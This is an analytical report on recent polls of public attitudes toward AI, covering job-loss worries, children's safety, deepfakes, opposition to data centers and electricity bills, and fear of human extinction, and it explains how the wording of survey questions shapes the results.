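Expectations that AI will reduce jobs have risen most among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Seventy-one percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent, level with the middle-aged. Adults 65 and over were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 63 percent.

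A survey by Gallup and Bentley University found nearly the same jump in a single year. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share of all adults rose from 73 to 79 percent, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 79 percent is higher than Pew's figure even though Gallup asked about a shorter period, probably because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 14 percent did. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 83 percent expected fewer jobs.

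The national figure from Pew's general question about AI hides a similar change. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

The youngest workers don't seem especially worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 81 percent of Generation Z, the adults born from 1997 on, expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any other generation. But only 26 percent of those with jobs were concerned about their own, compared with 34 percent of millennials, the generation before them. Gallup's August survey found more worry among workers aged 18 to 44 (34 percent) than among older workers (19 percent), but the younger group includes both Generation Z and millennials.

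Both pollsters put the question only to people who have jobs, which is probably a better explanation than complacency. Neither pollster's figure for workers includes a graduate who has sent out 200 applications without an answer, though she may be the person AI has most clearly harmed, or may believe she is. The omission matters more than usual in 2026. Brown and Rothschild (2026) pointed out in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that layoffs were historically low while hiring was weak. In a labor market like that, AI would do most of its damage by reducing the number of jobs employers advertise, and asking people whether their present job will become obsolete is a poor way to detect it.

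British adults also worry more for the young than for themselves. King's College London (2026) had the pollster Opinium survey 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. Over half expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and more than a fifth feared that rapid job losses could lead to civil unrest, according to The Independent's *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that half the parents thought AI could hurt their children's career prospects, yet only one in three parents with children under 30 had talked to their child about how AI would affect their future, even though such a conversation takes little effort.

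### How many people count as "you"

The gap between worry for the country and worry for oneself is much smaller when the question about oneself includes people close to the respondent. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* described a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a group on the political left. It found that 73 percent worried about AI causing job losses in the United States and 62 percent were concerned that AI would affect them or people close to them, a gap of 11 points compared with Quinnipiac's 40. Konduparty (2026) noted that worry about job loss in one's own household, which Ipsos measured in June 2026, was broadly shared across age groups, sexes and levels of education.

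The table lists the American figures by the group of people they concern, from the broadest to the narrowest. One figure is from Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats.

| What people expected or worried about | Source of the figure | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the country within 20 years | McClain and Park | All adults | 71% |
| AI affecting them or people close to them | Common Dreams | Working-class voters | 62% |
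| They or a family member losing a job to AI within a year | Blue Rose Research | Online panels | 56% |
| AI putting them or someone in their household out of work | Konduparty | All adults | 53% |
| AI making their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University | Workers | 30% |
| Technology making their own job obsolete | Saad | Workers | 27% |
| Technology eliminating their own job within five years (thought likely) | LatestLY | Workers | 18% |

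Arithmetic accounts for much of the drop from household worry to individual worry. Suppose a household has two workers and each job has a 30 percent chance of causing worry. If the chances are independent, 51 percent of such households (1 − 0.7²) will have at least one worrying job, which is close to what Ipsos found. This is a simplification, because some households have no workers and couples often do similar work. But asking about the household instead of the individual can produce a majority worried about losing work to AI.

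The time limit, by contrast, seems to make little difference. Blue Rose asked about the next year and got a slightly higher figure than Ipsos, whose question had no such limit, so respondents probably aren't estimating dates.

### What naming AI added

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports the results of several survey questions from March 2026. Seventy-nine percent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and the same share were concerned about young people finding fewer openings because of AI. Fifty-six percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, compared with 52 percent when the question didn't mention a cause.

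The share concerned about losing a job for any reason should be at least as high as the share concerned about losing one to AI, but it was 4 points lower. On both questions 6 percent gave no clear answer, so the share who were "not concerned" was 4 points lower when the question was about AI.

Blue Rose lists a single sample for these items, 6,594 people from online panels, and does not state whether each person answered both. If they all did, then at least 4 percent were concerned about losing a job to AI without being concerned about losing one at all. If a random half answered each version, the margin of error on the difference would be

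1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 3,297 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 3,297) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, and perhaps 3 after weighting. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

Psychologists know this pattern well from other subjects, where a specific, vivid event can seem more likely to people than the broader event that includes it. If an interviewer asks Ruth, the bookkeeper, whether she is concerned about losing her job in the next year, she might think of her employer, a plumbing supplier with steady business, and say no. But if the interviewer mentions AI, she might think of the software that now reads invoices by itself and say yes. This isn't strictly an error, because concern is a feeling, and she may mind being replaced by a program more than being let go in a slump.

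The four-point effect is small, and the more important figure may be the 52 percent who were already concerned about a family member losing work for any reason. Most of the 56 percent would presumably have been concerned even if AI chatbots did not exist, so that figure measures general insecurity at least as much as fear of AI.

The 79 percent may include people who feel safe at work but object that the government has no plan, and people who agreed partly because they distrust the government. In its summary, Blue Rose described this result as worry about the "displacement of entire industries", which was the subject of a different survey question.

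*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favors new technology, argued that Blue Rose had built the whole survey to test Democratic messages, with false choices and loaded language that prepared people to give the desired answers. The complaint about false choices is fair for the policy questions. Blue Rose had people choose between helping workers at the expense of tech profits and helping tech companies profit "while eliminating jobs", and 58 percent chose the workers, against 20 percent for the companies, a predictable result given the wording. The complaint about loaded language is weaker for the job worries, because Blue Rose's question about an economy "rigged for the elite" came from a survey in December 2025, three months before the job questions. ITIF also accepted that the underlying anxieties are real.

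A less slanted question in the same March survey was about how the government should protect people from AI job losses. Fifty-four percent wanted it to ensure that new jobs were available, 17 percent preferred direct payments, and 15 percent wanted no intervention. Trump voters (51 percent) were almost as likely as Harris voters (57 percent) to favor ensuring new jobs.

### How much of the job worry comes from experience

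In a poll of 18- to 34-year-olds by Axios and Generation Lab, 27 percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) added that research suggests the true share of job losses from AI is smaller. That share is hard to compare with the poll result because dozens of people can know about the same layoff. If 3 workers in 1,000 had lost a job to AI and everybody knew 100 workers, about 26 percent of people would know at least one who had (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). So the respondents could be right, although some are surely blaming AI for ordinary layoffs, as employers sometimes do.

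National statistics suggest that people expect more job loss than has occurred so far. Brown and Rothschild reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. In the same weeks, 48 percent of adults told Pew they were very concerned about people being unable to find work, the highest share since Pew began asking in 2022, when it was 27 percent. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

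Brown and Rothschild thought that fear of AI might already be lowering people's confidence in the job market. That may be true, but the timing only partly fits. The biggest jump in Pew's series, from 31 to 40 percent, came between January and September 2024, well before the sharp rise in AI job worries that Quinnipiac measured. Weak hiring would make people anxious even without AI. In September 2026, Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at only 46 percent.

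### Children

Concerns about children and AI include the harm that chatbots and fake images might do to a child, AI's effect on schooling, and whether there will be jobs for children when they finish school. These concerns have little to do with one another, and pollsters have measured those about schooling and jobs better than those about safety.

The most quoted figure on safety is that 14 percent of Americans call it their top AI fear. News outlets reported it in May 2026, but JL Partners had surveyed the more than 3,000 respondents between December 2025 and February 2026, apparently for the *Daily Mail*. The blog article *America's AI Fears Exposed* gives the fullest account of the results.

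The 14 percent who made children's safety their first choice can't be compared directly with the 37 percent who put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns, the highest such figure in the article. If everyone picks three concerns, the top-three shares add up to 300 percent and the first choices to 100, so a concern with 37 percent would on average be the first choice of about 12 percent. By that measure, children's safety ranks at least as high as fraud. It may be a worry that fewer people hold but hold strongly, which would matter for who acts.

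Concern about children's safety was especially common among adults aged 18 to 49. But adults aged 30 to 49 were the least alarmed when JL Partners asked about AI's overall effect on children. In that age group, 14 percent called the effect very negative and another 14 percent called it very positive, while one in three people over 65 called it very negative. Across the whole sample, 48 percent called the effect negative.

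Many people between 30 and 49 have children at home, so the group with the most direct experience seems to have the mildest general opinion. The findings are compatible, because a parent may regularly see a chatbot help a child with homework and still fear that one conversation will go terribly wrong. Older people see less of this everyday use and rely mainly on the news. This explanation is a guess, because the survey grouped people by age and not by whether they were parents.

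In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent in April 2025. Women were more likely than men to think so (69 percent to 59), and Democrats more likely than Republicans (70 to 61). Among Generation Z, 68 percent expected more harm than good, compared with 47 percent of the oldest generation, many of whom had no opinion.

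Surveys often find support for protecting children. In Britain, 67 percent wanted tighter restrictions on children using AI, according to *UK AI Compass*, published in June 2026. The publication mixes its statistics with quotations from worried citizens and reads rather like campaign material. "Tighter restrictions" could mean a minimum age for companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner), a ban on phones in class or a parental password, which would have different downsides and opponents. Anthropic found support among Americans for a government role in child safety, but that finding is similarly vague about what the government would do.

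### Deepfakes

People can use deepfakes to scam a grandfather into wiring money, fabricate a political candidate's statements, or create fake nude images of a schoolgirl. These uses harm different people and fall under different laws, but pollsters often treat them as one worry. YouGov grouped fraud, scams, crime, deepfakes and abusive uses of AI under one heading in a British project that used an AI interviewer to collect people's views. The "political chaos" item in the August 2025 Ipsos survey was similarly broad. Futurism explained that it covered many kinds of disinformation from rival countries, including videos of events that never happened.

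Fraud seems to be people's greatest worry about AI when surveys list it separately. In the JL Partners survey, 37 percent put it among their top three worries, compared with 32 percent for inaccurate chatbots, 28 percent for surveillance and 18 percent for political bias in AI. The FBI counted nearly $900 million in losses from AI-related crime in a year, over two-thirds of it from fake investment schemes, some of which used invented celebrity endorsements. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after a video call in which criminals impersonated its chief financial officer. Most people have never been on such a call, but scammers can clone a relative's voice for a phone call from a short recording, and many people have posted recordings of themselves online.

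The best figures on election deepfakes measure support for policies. Quinnipiac found that 38 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio from political ads, 45 percent wanted it to require disclosure, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. Democrats leaned toward a ban and Republicans toward disclosure, but 12 percent in each party wanted no regulation.

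A 2025 survey of over 1,400 California residents by the advocacy group TechEquity did use the word "deepfakes". Futurism reported that deepfakes were the top concern, at 64 percent, ahead of disinformation at 59 percent. These percentages appear to describe only the residents who were worried about AI. If that means the 55 percent who were more concerned than excited, about 35 percent of all respondents named deepfakes.

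Many more people have come across a deepfake than have lost a job to AI. In March 2026, 28 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The true share must be higher, because people who never found out would have said no. But the question also covered harmless fakes. Someone who forwarded a clip of a bear on a trampoline and then learned it was fake would be counted in the 28 percent without having been harmed.

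Seventy-six percent of Generation Z were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, compared with 35 percent of baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964. But Generation Z was also more likely to have shared a fake by mistake, at 38 percent compared with 18 percent. Young people may share more videos, or they may discover their mistakes sooner because a friend corrects them in the comments, so the figures don't show which generation is easier to fool. Still, being fooled doesn't seem to have shaken young people's confidence much. Quinnipiac published no earlier results for either question, so it is hard to judge whether encounters with fakes have become more common since 2025.

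Sexual deepfakes are the hardest kind to measure with surveys of adults. Their most likely targets are girls and young women, who make up a small part of any national sample. Many of them are too young for pollsters to interview. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved generative AI and the sexual exploitation of children. The number of children involved could be very different.

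## Surveys on electricity bills and data centers nearby

People can notice a higher electricity bill more easily than most harms from AI, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), 77 percent of respondents worried that data centers would increase their electricity rates. Only 34 percent of voters believed data centers were already driving up their electricity costs, according to the Rainey Center, a policy research group.

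### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A large data center can use hundreds of megawatts around the clock, and other customers may share the cost of supplying it. Utilities buy much of their power at wholesale prices, which rise when extra demand forces grid operators to run more expensive plants. In some regions utilities also pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks, and the price of these promises rises when supply looks tight. If the data center needs new power lines, regulators often let the utility spread the cost across everyone on the network. But the data center also pays for its electricity, which helps cover the fixed costs of existing lines and plants. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours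 and the grid can serve it with existing equipment, they fall to 8.3 cents. If serving it takes another $50 million a year, they rise to 12.5 cents.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the PJM Interconnection power market, provides a good estimate of the present cost. PJM operates the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. According to Utility Dive (2026), the monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour of PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of the total, to existing and forecast data centers. If its supplier passed on the whole cost, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay a little over $9 a month for it. The estimate covers only capacity, so the full effect is probably larger. Still, wholesale power cost $37 per megawatt-hour more than a year earlier, and the capacity cost of data centers could account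 for at most 28 percent of that increase.

Much of the capacity cost comes from data centers that haven't been built yet. According to the monitor's analysis of an earlier auction, summarized in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), speculative forecasts of data-center demand raised capacity prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4 percent. A family in Ohio could therefore be right that data centers have raised its electricity bill even if none has opened nearby.

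Researchers disagree about whether data centers raised bills in earlier years. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centers lowered average American rates between 2015 and 2024. By their estimate, each 10 percent increase in a state's data-center capacity reduced residential rates by about 0.4 percent, because fixed costs were spread over more sales. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. To isolate the effect of data centers, they used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan had assigned to each state. This method relies on a strong assumption, that highway length affects electricity prices only through data centers once population and the size of the economy are taken into account.

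In New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University compared household electricity bills by ZIP code across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. Bills were about $2 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, but the difference shrank to 90 cents, too small to distinguish from zero, when Garimella compared those ZIP codes only with places that had similar bills beforehand. Because utilities usually set rates across their whole territory, Garimella also compared territories and again found no clear effect. However, a Georgia Tech working paper cited in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found a small average increase in some counties after their first data center arrived.

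The data used by Garimella and by Watten and colleagues end in 2024, before most of the very large facilities planned for AI. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-center projects running. In that scenario, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or nearly $15 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for the rest. If developers can build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase is 0.92 cents. Developers are unlikely to build everything they announce, so the real increase may be smaller. The evidence is stronger for worrying about future bills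 than for blaming data centers for the increases up to 2024.

### How opinion turned

Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026) reported that 43 percent of Americans supported having a data center near home and 42 percent opposed it in an August 2025 survey for Heatmap, a climate news outlet. By May 2026, 21 percent supported it and 71 percent opposed it. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported that, in the same survey series, opposition was 51 percent in February 2026 and 75 percent in August, when more than six in ten were strongly opposed. Opposition thus rose 33 points in a year, including 20 points between February and May, and wording can't explain the rise because the pollster, Embold Research, never changed the question.

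Opposition also rose sharply in a second series, which started lower. Rowland reported that the share of Americans opposed to data centers within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to half in October. After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition lower than Heatmap had in August. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), however, reported exit polls in which about three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their community. People may picture different distances when a pollster says "three miles" or "your community", and some surveys make it easier to stay neutral, so the change within a series is more reliable than the level in any one poll.

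Few people can have come to oppose data centers because they lived near one. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026) surveyed 1,500 likely voters in February 2026 and found that 8 percent said they lived close to a data center, while 47 percent did not know where the ones in their area were. KFGO reported a Milltown poll in which only 8 percent of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Most people must have learned about data centers from the news, campaigns or other people.

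Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that data centers had active opponents in Wisconsin but hardly any visible defenders. He called the backlash the fastest development in the poll's 15 years in the state. Zaller's model, in which people answer survey questions from whatever messages they have recently taken in, predicts that opinion would move quickly under such conditions. Mike Greenfield, who heads Embold Research, thought the opposition was "mostly about energy costs". Both explanations could be right, since rising bills would make a one-sided message about bills easier to believe.

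### Distance from home

Lundry reports that New Jersey voters in an October 2026 Stockton University poll split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. A month earlier, Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh* (2026) surveyed 1,004 New Jersey adults from a randomly recruited panel. It found more opposition overall, and opposition rose similarly the closer the data centers were to home.

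| Where the data center would be | Stockton University, October: % opposed | Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, September: % opposed | Rutgers-Eagleton Poll: % strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own town or city | 65 | 72 | 54 |
| Neighboring county | – | 64 | 42 |
| New Jersey | 52 | 62 | 39 |
| The country as a whole | 40 | – | – |

In the Rutgers-Eagleton results, distance affects how strongly people object more than whether they object. Opposition is 10 points lower for a data center somewhere in the state than for one in respondents' own town, and strong opposition is 15 points lower. Strong opponents are presumably more likely than mild ones to attend a planning meeting.

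The 13-point difference between the state and the town in the Stockton poll probably comes from noise, traffic, land or appearance rather than electricity bills. New Jersey is on the PJM grid, so a data center at the other end of the state, or even in Virginia, can raise a household's bill about as much as one down the road. The 12-point difference between the country and the state could be partly about bills, because a data center in Texas, on a separate grid, doesn't affect bills in New Jersey. This reasoning assumes that people know how utilities spread costs, and many may not. Garimella noted that when a household's bill jumps by $30 or $40 and its members then read about a new data center nearby, the connection feels obvious.

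Opposition to data centers doesn't always depend on how close they would be. Wood (2026), in *Most Maryland residents don't want new data centers, UMBC poll finds*, reported that over three-quarters of Marylanders opposed new data centers both in the state and in their own communities. In Pennsylvania, six in ten likely voters did not want the United States to build data centers for AI at all (The Inquirer, 2026), compared with the 40 percent of New Jersey voters who opposed them nationally. The Pennsylvania poll took place in August, during a race for governor in which both candidates were promising limits on data centers.

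### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

TrueDot, a polling firm, asked 1,952 registered voters nationwide in October 2026 what worried them about data centers. Lundry reports that higher electricity bills came first at 23 percent, followed by AI harms and grid strain at 15 percent each and water use at 13 percent. OpenAI paid for the survey, and the result suits the company fairly well, because an AI company can more easily offer to pay for more electricity than persuade people that its product is safe.

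Other surveys that asked for reasons also put electricity high on the list, but the rank of bills depends on how the pollster divides the answers. Pluribus News reported that Gallup's respondents gave water use and energy consumption (18 percent each) as reasons for opposing data centers more often than higher utility bills (15 percent). Bills and grid strain add up to 38 percent in TrueDot's survey, while bills and energy consumption add up to 33 percent in Gallup's, or less if some people gave both reasons. So in both surveys roughly a third of people think first of electricity in some form, but bills rank first in TrueDot's and third in Gallup's.

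*POLLING MEMO*, from the clean-energy campaign group Climate Power, used a method closer to max-diff. Voters saw random pairs of data-center issues and chose the more concerning one in each pair. They chose utility costs 64 percent of the time and energy consumption 59 percent. An average issue would be chosen half the time, so utility costs ranked ahead of the other issues, but not overwhelmingly.

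The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere inferred people's reasons from their other answers instead of asking for them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from a Harvard climate institute, describes the survey, which YouGov conducted among 1,000 Americans in November 2025. People said whether they would support a data center in their area. They also said how they expected a large facility there to affect five things: the price of electricity, pollution, lasting jobs, the growth of the economy and the quality of life. Ansolabehere then looked for the beliefs that best separated supporters from opponents. In simplified form, such an analysis fits an equation like

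support = a + b₁(prices) + b₂(pollution) + b₃(jobs) + b₄(growth) + b₅(quality of life) + u

where b₁ measures how much support differs between people who expect different things of electricity prices but agree about the other four effects, and u covers everything left out.

When Ansolabehere considered only beliefs about prices, people who thought a data center would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. Only 8 percent of people, about 80, expected lower prices, so the 36-point estimate is imprecise. The link between expected prices and support weakened by about half when Ansolabehere took the other four beliefs into account. Expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other belief.

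The two methods can give different results even if everybody answers honestly, because a statistical analysis can only detect the effects of beliefs on which people differ. Suppose all the residents of a town expect a data center to raise their bills, and all of them mind, but only some also expect noise. Most might name bills as their main worry. But a belief that everyone shares could not explain why some residents oppose the project and others accept it, so the analysis would attribute the difference entirely to noise. In Ansolabehere's survey, 66 percent expected higher electricity prices, which leaves enough disagreement for the statistical method to work, but less than an even split would.

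Quality of life also overlaps with the other beliefs. Ruth, the bookkeeper, may expect a data center to make her town a worse place to live because she would have less money left after paying for power. If she opposes it for that reason, the equation counts an effect of her bill as an effect of quality of life. If all of the weakening comes from people like Ruth, 36 points is the better measure of how much bills matter. If it comes from people who dislike industrial projects and expect every bad effect from them, half of that is closer. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities. And since "worse for my community" means almost the same as "I'm against it", some people may have decided to oppose the data center before saying it would make their community worse.

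People's stated reasons for opposing a data center may be unreliable. They don't always know why they dislike something, and they may cite higher bills because that reason is familiar and respectable. Their real objection may be that they would hate to look at the building, which is harder to tell a pollster. TrueDot also asked about worries, which aren't quite reasons for opposition, because someone can worry about bills and still want the jobs.

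The survey's timing matters at least as much as its method. Ansolabehere's respondents gave data centers an average score of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), so the survey took place before most of the shift in opinion. It can help explain who opposed data centers in late 2025, but not why so many people changed their minds the following spring.

### Opposition to AI, a building or a bill

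In late 2025, Americans rated data centers much like other large industrial projects. On the same scale, Ansolabehere's respondents gave petrochemical plants 0.37, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. If AI had been the main objection then, data centers should have scored much worse than car factories.

Growing fear of AI doesn't explain the later turn in opinion very well either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported that opposition to a data center in people's own area had risen by 12 points since March 2026, while their expectations about AI and views on regulating it had barely changed. Worry about AI is also not enough on its own to produce such a backlash. Britons worry about AI and jobs too, but Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) described the opposition as so far unique to the United States.

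Brookings nonetheless argued that data centers had become a way for people to express wider fears about AI, including lost jobs and a lack of control over the technology. Residents can't vote on what an AI company releases, but they can object when a data center seeks local permits. Brookings could be right even if attitudes to AI had not changed, since people who had long disliked AI might have discovered in 2026 that there was something nearby they could oppose.

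Differences between groups give this argument some support. In the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, and Democrats were also more negative about AI's effect on jobs (52 percent to 24 percent). Adults under 35 used AI the most, but they were also the most opposed to data centers in the state (73 percent) and the most negative about AI's effect on jobs (58 percent). However, Democrats and adults under 35 were also the most worried about AI's effect on the environment, a concern that applies to data centers as much as to AI itself.

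The distance results put a rough upper limit on how many people oppose data centers because of AI itself. Somebody with that objection has little reason to mind a data center less when it is far away. So at most about 40 percent of New Jersey voters, the share who opposed data centers nationally, could have been objecting to AI, and some of them must have been thinking of water or power instead. The same reasoning gives a limit of 60 percent in Pennsylvania. TrueDot's 15 percent for AI harms is probably too low, because it leaves out people for whom AI is a second or third objection. AI itself may matter to a large minority of opponents, but these surveys don't show which harms they have in mind, and there is no sign that many of them are thinking of extinction.

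Pollsters often mention both objections in one question, which makes them harder to separate. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults about a local data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology", and 65 percent were opposed. Pollsters could measure how much that phrase adds to opposition by omitting it for a random half of the sample.

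People who oppose data centers only because of their electricity bills should object less if someone else pays the extra cost. In a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll reported in E&E News' *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*, 65 percent of New Jersey voters favored pausing construction until the state had built more power plants, a condition that wouldn't address opposition to AI. However, the pollster supplied that condition, and a union of operating engineers sponsored the poll. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher rates, but Heatmap's measure of opposition still rose from 51 percent in February to 71 percent in May. Many people had probably never heard of the pledge, and others may not have believed it.

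## Extinction: what people say and how the wording changes it

About a quarter to three quarters of Americans seem to fear extinction from AI, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

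Many of the 73 percent may have been picturing people misusing AI rather than an AI that turns on people. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm, and 12 percent had no opinion. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can consistently say that AI threatens human survival. Because people had to choose one, the 33 percent leaves out anyone who fears autonomous AI but fears human misuse more.

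### The questions side by side

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Three years later, YouGov (2026) found that 45 percent were, including 18 percent who were very concerned.

Politico instead asked how large the risk is, in an online survey of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran on September 13–15, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.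 News reports described the top three answers as "about two-thirds" of the public, though they add up to 63 percent. "Moderate" was probably the middle of the scale, where people without a firm view tend to settle, and without it the total is 37 percent. It is unclear whether the 17 percent were almost certain that AI will destroy humanity or only that it could.

Two 2023 surveys worded the question differently. In January, 55 percent told Monmouth University they were worried about artificially intelligent machines one day posing a risk to humanity's existence. A few months later, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about specific time frames. It estimated that 22 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10 years.

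| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Worried that AI could one day put humanity's existence at risk | Monmouth University, January 2023 | 55% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
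| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, 2026 (registered voters) | 27% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 9% |

In the spring 2026 YouGov survey, extinction worried fewer people than AI's harms to society did, but more than harm to their own working lives. YouGov showed each person 10 of 15 possible results of AI and measured concern on the same scale as for extinction. Eighty-one percent were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes and 76 percent about AI replacing human jobs. Even the result that worried the fewest people, AI reinforcing society's biases, concerned 65 percent, 20 points more than the end of the human race. Only 36 percent of employed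 people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI.

### Why the figures differ

Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with than YouGov's, which asked about AI actually causing the end of humanity. Quinnipiac asked only about a potential threat to human survival, and a person can accept that AI could pose one while being sure that humanity will survive.

YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18 percent chose in 2026, while about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who took a side, 55 percent were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74 percent in Quinnipiac's. The "not sure" option therefore accounts for 8 or 9 points of the 28-point gap. The rest must come from the wording, the differences between a telephone poll and an online panel, and events in the six months between the surveys.

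People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. If Ruth, the bookkeeper, puts the chance at 5 percent, she can call it unlikely and still be very concerned, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. This could in principle explain why 73 percent were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll while 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely in the poll by the magazine The Argument. If everyone who thought it likely was also concerned, the remaining 46 percent were concerned even though they thought extinction unlikely or could not judge how likely it was.

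A second YouGov survey from April 2023 casts doubt on how many people reason like this. YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely various causes were to end humanity and how concerned they were about each. For AI, 46 percent were concerned and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. If many people worried about small chances, far more should have been concerned than thought it likely. For some other causes, fewer were concerned than thought them likely. For example, 62 percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one. Perhaps some people count a chance of one in five as "somewhat likely", but the comparison suggests that most people don't calculate a probability and then decide how much concern it deserves.

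The phrase "concerned about the possibility" is also ambiguous. Some people may answer with how worried they are, given how unlikely they think extinction is, while others may answer with how bad extinction would be, which makes it hard to say they have little concern.

Fewer people call extinction likely when a question sets a deadline. Rethink Priorities found this for AI, and YouGov found a similar effect for extinction in general. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end for any reason within the next thousand years, and 18 percent within ten years. Some of the gap between 70 and 51 percent comes from the 19 percent who were unsure about the next thousand years. But few people can have meant that a nuclear war would kill everybody more than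 a thousand years from now. More likely, respondents agreed that nuclear weapons could end humanity and thought about timing only when YouGov asked about it.

Lists lower the figure for AI too, but only when people have to choose from them. In the April 2023 survey, people rated AI and eight other possible causes of extinction separately, and 46 percent were concerned about AI, the same as when YouGov had asked about AI alone. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent).

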